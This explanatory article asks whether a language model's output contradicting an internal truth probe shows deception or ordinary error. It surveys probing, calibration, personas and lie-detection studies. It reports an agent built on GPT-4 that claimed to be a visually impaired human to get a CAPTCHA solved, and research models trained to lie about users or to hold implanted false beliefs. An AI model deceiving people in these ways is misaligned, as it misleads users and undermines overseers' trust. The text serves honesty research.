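# Why a language model's output can contradict what a probe says it knows, without a misaligned goal

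## The gap between what a probe reads and what a model says

Researchers can test whether a large language model has a fact right in two ways. They can ask the model, or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort true statements from false ones using only the numbers the model computes while it processes each statement. Sometimes the probe gives the correct answer and the model's output contradicts it, a mismatch called a knowledge-output gap.

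*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a language model assigns high probability to "yes", but a probe trained on the same model's internal numbers picks "no". Sting became famous as a musician in the band the Police, so a loose association could easily explain the "yes". It is harder to explain why the probe could still recover the right answer from inside the model.

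One explanation, divergent motivation, is that the model knows the truth but says something false because doing so serves a goal that its developers or users did not intend. If this were correct, it would be alarming, because it would mean that a system can withhold information from the people who rely on it. Most of the competing explanations don't involve a goal.

### Hidden states and queries

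A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for each token. LLaMA2-7b has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

The last step, the readout, turns the final hidden state, *h*, into a probability for every possible next token. For a yes-or-no question, the readout reduces to a single number, which Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write as *m* = *u* · *h*. Here *u* is the difference between the two vectors that the model uses to score "yes" and "no". If the model must choose one of those two tokens, it answers "yes" when *m* is positive and "no" when *m* is negative. Since *h* contains thousands of numbers but the answer depends only on the sign of *m*, *h* can easily contain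 a fact that the answer doesn't reflect.

To query a model is to ask it directly and read either its answer or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. What the model "says" therefore depends partly on how the experimenter chooses to ask. Liu and colleagues compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" after rescaling them to add up to one. For longer answers, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores a candidate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. It also uses a version that corrects for length, because long answers otherwise score lower just because they have more tokens. The paper's other method is to show the model a question with a candidate answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "True".

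Comparing a probe with a query requires a measure that works for both, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked true item scores higher than a randomly picked false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. Unlike accuracy, which depends heavily on the cut-off between "true" and "false", AUROC is unaffected by it. Villuri and colleagues report an extreme case in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and answered "yes" every time. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, but a probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.96.

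Gekhman and colleagues similarly define a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with plausible wrong ones and measuring how often the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its hidden states ranks the correct answer higher more often than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a margin too large to be noise. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions such as "who wrote this book?" and "who is this person married to?". The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gaps are evidently common in plain trivia, where it is hard to see what goal a wrong answer would serve.

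### How a truth probe works

The procedure in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is a good one to learn from because every part of it is simple. The study used three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of openly available models.

The researchers began with short, uncontroversial statements built from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and labelled each one true or false. For the false city statements, they chose each country with the same frequency as in the true ones, so that a probe could not succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

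To decide which hidden state to read, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and stored its hidden states. They then copied these, one at a time, into a run on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and checked whether the model's verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying the hidden states at the end of the sentence and at its full stop had a clear effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose the full stop at layer 15.

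Each statement now corresponds to one vector, *x*, and one label. After subtracting the average vector, they fitted a logistic regression, which looks for a direction θ such that

*p*(*x*) = σ(θ · *x*)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, and then tested on whole datasets that the probe had never seen. Reading the finished probe is easy: run the model over a new statement, take the hidden state from the same place, compute *p*, and call the statement true if *p* is above one half.

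The probes worked surprisingly well on new material. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers scored above 95% on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting probable text. The words "The city of Paris is not in" are very likely to be followed by "France", which makes the sentence false, so among negated statements the more probable ones tend to be false. Probes that they trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true negated statements from false ones. The truth probes were therefore detecting more than how probable the text was.

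A further experiment tested whether the model uses the direction θ when it classifies statements as true or false. If it does, adding θ to the hidden state of a false statement should make the model classify that statement as true. The experiment compared the logistic probe with a simpler one, whose direction points from the average false statement to the average true one. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects on the 13-billion-parameter model differed greatly. When both had been trained on city statements and their negations, adding the logistic direction moved the model's verdict on false statements 33% of the way to its verdict on true ones, while adding the simpler direction moved it 85% of the way. A probe can thus be accurate even if the model hardly uses the probe's direction.

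Marks and Tegmark are open about a further limit. All their statements are uncontroversial, so their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

### Why researchers read the gap as lying

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a good predictor of text needs some record of whether the last sentence was true. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people used to believe this, while text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. If such a record exists, a classifier should be able to find it in the model's internal state.

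"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. It trained a probe, a small neural network, on a model's activations for five topics at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. When OPT-6.7b was given a few labelled examples in its prompt and asked to judge the sentences itself, it averaged about 54%, barely better than guessing.

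The researchers supplied those sentences, but a lie is something the speaker says. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and rose to 71% at best after they tuned the cut-off on part of the data. So the evidence is weakest for the title's claim. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts a more basic fault that Levinstein and Herrmann soon found. Azaria and Mitchell had trained the classifier only on affirmative sentences, and it failed on sentences with a "not" in them.

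The paper gives three reasons why a model might write a sentence that its own hidden states then indicate is false, none of which involves a motive. First, a model writes one token at a time and can't go back to change earlier ones. After writing "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 finished with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong, but few correct endings remained by then. Second, a truth may have many possible wordings and a falsehood only one, so the false wording can be more probable than any one of the true ones. Third, models often choose tokens at random, weighted by probability, and sometimes choose a bad one.

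Later writers repeated the title's idea more often than these qualifications. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces an account in which a mismatch between activations and output "suggests that the model is behaving dishonestly", though it adds that the reliability of such methods needs more work. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a "lie detector" built from activations and reports that it responds to both deliberate falsehoods and hallucinations (confident fabrications). A user therefore cannot tell from the detector alone which one occurred.

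There were reasons to take seriously the possibility that models lie. Marks and Tegmark cite a case OpenAI documented, in which an agent built on GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The agent told the person that it was a human with impaired vision. In its private scratchpad, it had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The agent had written down its purpose, which is evidence that a probe's output of "false" does not provide.

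Whether people interpret the gap as lying or as ordinary error matters a good deal. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes an honest model as one that asserts only what it believes, and points out that people can monitor such a model far more effectively. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two hopes for lie detection. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, useful even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% assurance that the model does not believe it has some particular goal. A safety case could rest on such a claim, but a detector that mistakes ordinary error for lying, or lying for error, would undermine it.

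### The Codex test of misalignment

To get from "the probe and the output disagree" to "the model is misaligned", one needs a definition of misalignment that an experiment can check. An early one appears in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that describes OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. It counts a model as "intent misaligned" if the model outputs B where the user would prefer A, and two further clauses hold:

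- (a) the model is capable of outputting A instead;
- (b) the model is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

Here, a model is "capable" of a task if prompting, light fine-tuning, direct changes to its internals or a similar technique can get it to do the task by drawing out an existing ability rather than adding a new one. A model also counts as capable of a task if it can do another task that requires the first.

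The Codex researchers applied the test to buggy code. They preceded each programming problem with three worked examples, which were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs such as an off-by-one error. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the difference grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers took the good results after correct examples as evidence for clause (a). For clause (b), they assumed that light fine-tuning could easily teach the model to recognise the instruction. They concluded that Codex was misaligned. They thought that any confusion caused by the buggy prompts was unlikely to matter much, since the model's training code contains plenty of similar bugs.

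The same test applies to the Sting example, where A is "no", B is "yes", and the user presumably wants the truth. A probe that outputs "no" is supposed to support clause (a) by showing that the model has the right answer somewhere inside it. This support is indirect because the probe learned from labelled examples, so someone still has to show that the ability belongs to the model. An experiment like the one in which Marks and Tegmark added a direction to the hidden states gives more direct support, because it changes the model's own output.

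A truth probe provides no evidence for clause (b). Its training labels record whether statements are true, not whether the model registered that the user wanted a true one. The assumption that the user wanted a true statement also needs separate evidence, because someone who asks for a line of dialogue from a confused character does not want the correct answer.

Even a model that meets every clause need not have a divergent motive. The appendix says it is unclear how far models like Codex can be described as having intentions, and it explains the bugs without them. Codex continues a prompt in the style of the text it learned from, so confused code leads to more confused code. "Misaligned" in this sense describes a mismatch between what a model does and what its user wants. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns against forgetting the difference between such a mismatch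 and a divergent motive. If any unintended outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a label for all failures and no longer names a testable property.

### From a correct probe to a motive

The inference from "the probe is right and the output is wrong" to "the model has a divergent motive" takes four steps:

1. The probe reads the model's own knowledge.
2. That knowledge was available to the output.
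3. The model was doing the task the user meant.
4. A goal explains the difference.

Every step has to hold, and each one has known ways of failing.

Step 1 fails if the probe has learned a confound, a property that correlates with truth in its training data but not elsewhere. It also fails if the probe picks up the hidden state's representation of what some human would believe. Step 1 is also doubtful if the probe had low confidence and outperformed the query only because training on labelled examples gave it better-calibrated probabilities. Liu and colleagues therefore separate out the cases in which both probe and query are confident, but they caution that even these cases are not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

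Step 2 can fail because the model retrieves the right answer at one layer but does not use it in later computation. A constant bias towards "yes" in the readout can also outweigh a correct signal. Timing may also explain the gap, because a probe usually reads the hidden state at the end of a statement, after the model has already generated the words, as in the case of Pluto.

Step 3 fails if the model is speaking as a persona, a character or type of speaker whose beliefs it reproduces along with the style. It also fails if the model is repeating what people commonly say on the subject, including misconceptions, or if something in the prompt has changed which answer fits, as the buggy examples did for Codex.

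Step 4 can fail even when the other three hold. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to assert a falsehood may have picked up something like a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense that the assertion is false. To rule this out, they built 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One of them writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then tells the user it has no information about their gender. This let the researchers test lie detectors against verified beliefs. For detectors that rely on activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers) was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The same detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for.

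## Gaps produced by the way knowledge is measured

Probes and queries both return probabilities, and a probe that gives 55% to "no" is weak evidence that the model believes "no". If the probe slightly favors the correct answer while the model's output is confident and wrong, the two disagree even though nothing inside the model firmly contradicts the output. The Sting example, which looks like a conflict between a model's belief and its output, may be a disagreement of this kind.

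### Unsure probes and overconfident answers

Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements between the query and the probe by how confident each method was. In what they call confabulation, the query gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the probe has low confidence. In heterogeneity, each method does better on different questions, and the probe is more accurate overall only because it does better on more of them. They reserve "deception", a word they took from earlier papers, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong.

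They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, openly available models from 2019 and 2021, on three datasets. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions drawn from search queries. SciQ consists of science exam questions, for which the researchers kept the right answer and one wrong one. CREAK consists of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on hidden states from the model's last layer. The accuracies, in percent, were:

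| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, query | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, query | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

The probe outperformed the query in every comparison, though on BoolQ by only about a point. On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. They were common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. The queries on CREAK did no better than chance, which suggests a badly posed question at least as much as concealment. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and thought a better one would probably change the CREAK results in particular.

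Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. A method is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The GPT-J probes were well calibrated, while the queries were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. Because only the probes had learned from labelled examples, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and queried it directly. The fine-tuned model's answers were 6.9% more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ.

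To test for heterogeneity, they combined the two methods into an ensemble:

*p*_ensemble(*a* | *q*) = λ · *p*_probe(*a* | *q*) + (1 − λ) · *p*_query(*a* | *q*)

Here *q* is the question, *a* is a possible answer, and λ is the weight on the probe, chosen using 500 validation examples from each dataset. The ensemble beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. The output therefore contained correct information that the linear probe had missed, which counts against treating the probe as the model's real view and the output as a cover for it.

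### How a constant bias creates a gap

Overconfidence alone can't explain why a probe gets more answers right than the model's output, because shrinking every probability towards one half doesn't change which answer is more likely. A correction changes accuracy only if it moves some probabilities across one half, and the simplest correction that does so removes a constant bias towards one answer.

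A hypothetical model judges ten statements, half of them true. Its score for each is the log odds of "true" against "false", so it answers "true" when the score is above zero. A probe uses only this score, with a cut-off of 3.5 learned from labelled examples.

| Statement | In fact | Score | Model (cut-off 0) | Probe (cut-off 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | true | 5.1 | true | true |
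| Copper conducts electricity | true | 4.6 | true | true |
| Whales are mammals | true | 4.2 | true | true |
| Helium is lighter than air | true | 3.9 | true | true |
| Spiders are insects | false | 3.1 | true | false |
| Bolivia has no sea coast | true | 2.7 | true | false |
| Madrid is in Portugal | false | 2.4 | true | false |
| Ice is denser than liquid water | false | 1.9 | true | false |
| Penguins can fly | false | 1.5 | true | false |
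| Seven is an even number | false | 0.8 | true | false |

The model gets five statements right and the probe gets nine. Each of the five false statements produces a knowledge-output gap, yet the probe has no information that the output lacks. Both have an AUROC of 0.96, because the true statement has the higher score in 24 of the 25 pairs of one true and one false statement.

The bias can even produce what Liu and colleagues label "deception". For "Penguins can fly", a score of 1.5 means the model gives "true" a probability of 82%. Subtracting the constant 3.5 lowers that to 12%. The query and the corrected score are then opposed and both fairly confident, although they differ only by that constant.

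The small Qwen3 model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions is a real case of this kind. Villuri and colleagues found that the model's own "yes" minus "no" score, without a probe, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, but the scores were centred 4.6 standard deviations on the "yes" side of the cut-off. Using a single new threshold, fitted on different argument structures from those tested, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it moved the scores back to the cut-off while largely keeping their order. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy was lower when the scores were centred further from the cut-off (a rank correlation of −0.93).

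GPT2-XL and GPT-J are far weaker than current models, so their results are mostly of historical interest. In the newer Qwen3 family, the probe's lead over the model's own score shrank from 0.076 AUROC at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. However, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that the difference between probe and output accuracy generally narrowed with size but was still 9.6% for Qwen3-32B.

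The query method also matters in newer models. When Villuri and colleagues let models answer freely, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.8%, below the 93.2% of the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, partly because 113 of the larger model's 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". When they compared only the probabilities of those two words, the larger model scored higher. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues measured a small gap for Llama largely because of one query method, which asked the model whether a candidate answer was correct. If they had used only their other two methods, Llama would have appeared to know much more than it could express.

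### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe learns at least a threshold from labelled examples. If it has thousands of weights, it can learn much more, including patterns that the model itself never uses. If it learns such patterns, the "knowledge" in a knowledge-output gap comes partly from the researcher's labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe memorising answers. They were studying whether ELMo, an earlier language model, encodes parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have encoded these random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy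 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy.

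Choosing a layer raises the same problem. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Researchers using truth probes commonly pick the layer with the best accuracy, which may be the one where individual words are easiest to recognise.

These results bear on the truth probes in the previous section. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network, which is less selective than the linear probes Marks and Tegmark used. However, they tested it on a topic it had not seen in training, which guards against plain memorisation.

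*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnatural because they give each word a random but fixed tag. "Love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy would be pure memorisation. A probe that does badly on such a task is poor at memorising, but it may still have found another shortcut. For instance, if all the labelled examples come from contexts that call for truthful answers, the probe may be tracking the answer the task prescribes, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out.

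Researchers can design a control to test for a shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Hidden states from earlier in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

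### What the question alone gives away

A probe can also score well by using features of the question. Many studies train a probe on the hidden state just before the model starts its answer, to predict whether the answer will be right. But hard questions often look different from easy ones, so a classifier might predict mistakes from the question alone. A high probe score therefore may not mean that the model knew it was about to make a mistake.

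Test sets often mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a year in the question is enough to predict a wrong answer. Kazei (2026) addressed this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, which used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. He included obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. He compared the probe with classifiers that had only the question's words, its length and other simple features, its subject area and a rough label for its expected difficulty.

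For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state added little. The probe beat the best of these baselines by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and 3.0 points on questions about older facts, but did 2.5 points worse on obscure facts. All three differences were within the variation between test folds. The probe did better at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, beating the best baseline by 7.4 points. Kazei's explanation is that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its hidden states must encode that decision, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it.

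Two other studies found similar results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness on logic problems from the model's output probabilities and six facts about each problem, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states alone (0.683). Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the score by about 0.05, which counted as unresolved under the plan the study had fixed in advance. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own answers, ten surface features of the visible text matched or beat probes on hidden states in tests on new data.

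Probing studies often leave out such baselines. Without them, an accuracy of 80% or 90% doesn't show how much of the probe's success comes from the model.

### What happens when the wording changes

Firm knowledge should survive a change of wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from four families on true and false statements that they had altered by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes on each altered set, so a mismatch between a probe's training and test data could not by itself explain a lower score.

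Haller and colleagues tested how well Llama 3.1 8B's responses and internal representations separate simple true statements from false ones, using a linear probe, a neural network probe and a query. All three methods had an AUROC of 0.96 or higher on the original wording, but the scores dropped as the statements became less probable under the model. The researchers take this to mean that a model's representation of truth depends partly on how closely a statement resembles the model's training text. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test, so a correct answer in one wording does not guarantee a robust representation.

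Negation was an exception, because it did not harm the neural network probe after the researchers retrained it. The failure Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated sentences therefore seems to come from Azaria and Mitchell's trained classifier, and the model's hidden states may not have been at fault.

In this model, the query lost accuracy faster than either probe. Unusual wording alone could therefore widen a gap, though part of the difference may be because the probes had been retrained on the altered statements, while the query had only six examples in its prompt. The alterations, which included Yoda-like speech, were also artificial and unlike how most users write. Haller and colleagues note that more natural paraphrases are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

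Testing a probe on new kinds of question is a separate matter, because the probe stays fixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It reached 82% accuracy there but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where asking the model scored 63%. Training on 41 varied datasets raised the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%, against 65% for asking the model. Ten examples from each dataset were nearly enough to achieve this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports that truth probes generalise well. Narrow training evidently explains some of the earlier failures, but fully fine-tuning the model to judge truth did better still, at 78%. As with GPT2-XL, the model's output became more accurate than the probe once the model had similar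 training.

### When another model describes the activations

Some newer methods replace the probe with a second language model that describes the first model's activations in words. However, the second model may answer from its own knowledge rather than from those activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that use one language model to describe another's activations. One method inserts a hidden state into the describing model while it processes a question. The other fine-tunes the describing model to answer questions about activations. On facts such as a country's currency, the fine-tuned describer averaged 64% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same kind of model also scored 64% when it saw only the original text, so the test could not show that the descriptions revealed anything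 about the first model's internals.

The researchers then trained a model on profiles of invented people. When a person's country and tastes fitted their name, the fine-tuned describer named the country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these details among the people, accuracy fell sharply for most details, and the describer's answers matched the original profiles better than the shuffled ones learned by the model it was describing. When both the people and their details were invented, both describers scored zero. They also scored zero in a larger version of the test, although at least some of the information was present, since a linear probe averaged 25% where chance was 10%.

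*Activation Oracles* (2025) used the same kind of profiles and found that the form of the question also mattered. Fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts. For Llama and Qwen, the describing models did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models they described. An experimenter who asked only yes-or-no questions could easily conclude that the model was withholding facts, even though it gave most of them in answer to open-ended questions.

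### Gaps that survive the checks

Some gaps remain under these controls. Villuri and colleagues built a second test in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a claim about the ant's final position. Every false position was the true end point of some other path, so the model couldn't identify false claims from the position alone. On long paths that the model could not follow, both the probe and the model's own score were close to chance. On short paths, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.70 and the model's own score only 0.59, a gap that moving the cut-off can't close because AUROC doesn't depend on any single cut-off.

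Kazei's results also depended heavily on the model. On two other sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B improved predictions of correctness by 25 and 21 percentage points over the best baseline. For Qwen3-1.7B, the improvements were 4 and 10 points. Most of Llama's advantage remained after Kazei removed the questions Llama had refused to answer, and a probe trained on one set of questions kept about 81% of its margin on the others. The larger Qwen3-4B gained only about 6 points on PopQA, so size does not explain the difference.

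Kazei suggests that the clearest internal signal of error in his study came from Llama's later training. In one stage of that training, Meta tried to make the model more honest by teaching it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly. The published accounts of Qwen3 describe no similar stage. However, Kazei could not separate the effect of this training from other differences between the model families.

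## Answering in the voice of a persona

If a user tells a language model to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882, the model may say that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a medium that physicists no longer believe exists. A truth probe on the same model may well mark the claim false. This contradiction could pass every check in the previous section, but it wouldn't be a lie, because the user asked for Darwin's persona. Models also adopt personas when nobody has asked them to.

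### How a model takes on a speaker

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting human-written text, whether or not that text is true. An astronomer and an astrologer would continue the same sentence differently, so a good predictor has to infer what kind of speaker produced the text.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a model playing a character. Before the conversation starts, the developer inserts hidden text that introduces a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the model writes what such an assistant would plausibly say. One of the paper's examples is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions, because a well-informed person would have said so at the time. A probe would presumably give the same wrong answer, so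 the output would not contradict it. For the two to differ, the character must be wrong about something the model represents correctly.

At any point in a conversation, the model could be speaking as any of a range of characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and his co-authors compare it to a player in twenty questions who answers without having chosen an object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the model names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

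A chatbot can say something false by making it up, by playing an honest character who is mistaken, or by playing a deceiver. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a user can tell these apart from the chatbot's behaviour alone. Invented answers vary when the user regenerates them many times, while an honest character's mistakes stay much the same. A deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, but has to tell different people different things. They imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer lies to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know, so an investigator who plays both buyers can expose the deception.

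Their analysis covers base models, which are trained only to predict text. They say it is unclear how well the analysis applies to models that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning, such as commercial chatbots.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to those chatbots. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Some odd behaviour fits the proposal. When a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would.

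Marks and his co-authors compare the model to a novelist, and one of their examples applies directly to gaps between what a model knows and what it outputs. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may know better and want the character to be wrong, may believe the false figure, or may be using it for a purpose outside the story, such as sending a coded message to readers.

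A model answering as a persona is like a novelist writing a character who states a false figure. If the novelist believes the figure, a probe should find the same error. If the novelist knows it is false, the probe and the output will disagree, whether the figure is there to suit the character or to carry a coded message. Only the coded message resembles divergent motivation, and a truth probe cannot distinguish it from ordinary characterisation.

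### Fifteen personas from the past

The analogy suggests that a model can state a persona's false beliefs without changing how it represents the facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had the models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

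For each persona, they generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which the persona would probably have accepted, and 120 "era-false" statements on matching topics, which the persona would have rejected. All of the statements are false today, so if a persona raises the probe's score more for one set than for the other, the persona's opinions have somehow affected the hidden states.

They induced the personas in four ways:

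- a system prompt describing the character, its era and the limits of its knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, placed in the prompt without naming the person;
- persona fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character;
- character training, which teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

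The comparison models had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. These models were trained on bad medical advice. Afterwards, the Llama model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions on other subjects 6% of the time, up from 0%.

When asked about name, birthplace and occupation, Llama answered as the character 100% of the time with the system prompt, 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, and only about 50% of the time with the biographical questions and answers.

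Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. They retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false. They rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The table shows how far the target falsehoods moved up this scale, along with the results of two behavioural tests.

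| | Persona fine-tuning | Character training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probe shift | +0.05 | +0.124 | +0.28 |
| Llama, claim defended | 14.2% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Llama, claim used in reasoning | 34.5% | 70.1% | 82% |
| Qwen, probe shift | +0.04 | +0.089 | +0.15 |
| Qwen, claim defended | 17.3% | 41.6% | 43% |

Persona fine-tuning made Llama talk like Darwin but barely changed how it represented Darwin's mistakes. After training, false statements that were believed in his era averaged 0.43 on the probe's scale, while statements that are true today and that Darwin would also have accepted averaged 0.86. Training raised the average for the false statements by only 0.05, from about 0.38, so the probe already scored them well above typical falsehoods before any role-play.

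The probe shifts in the table are not strictly comparable. The character-training figures are the rise for era-believed statements minus the rise for era-false ones. The emergent misalignment figures cover only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. On ordinary factual statements, the misaligned Llama model's shift was +0.01.

### Whether the model stands by what it says

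The behavioural tests come from *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), who measured how deeply a model believes a fact. They checked whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to it when challenged, and whether its hidden states represent it the way they represent real knowledge. For these tests, they implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F.

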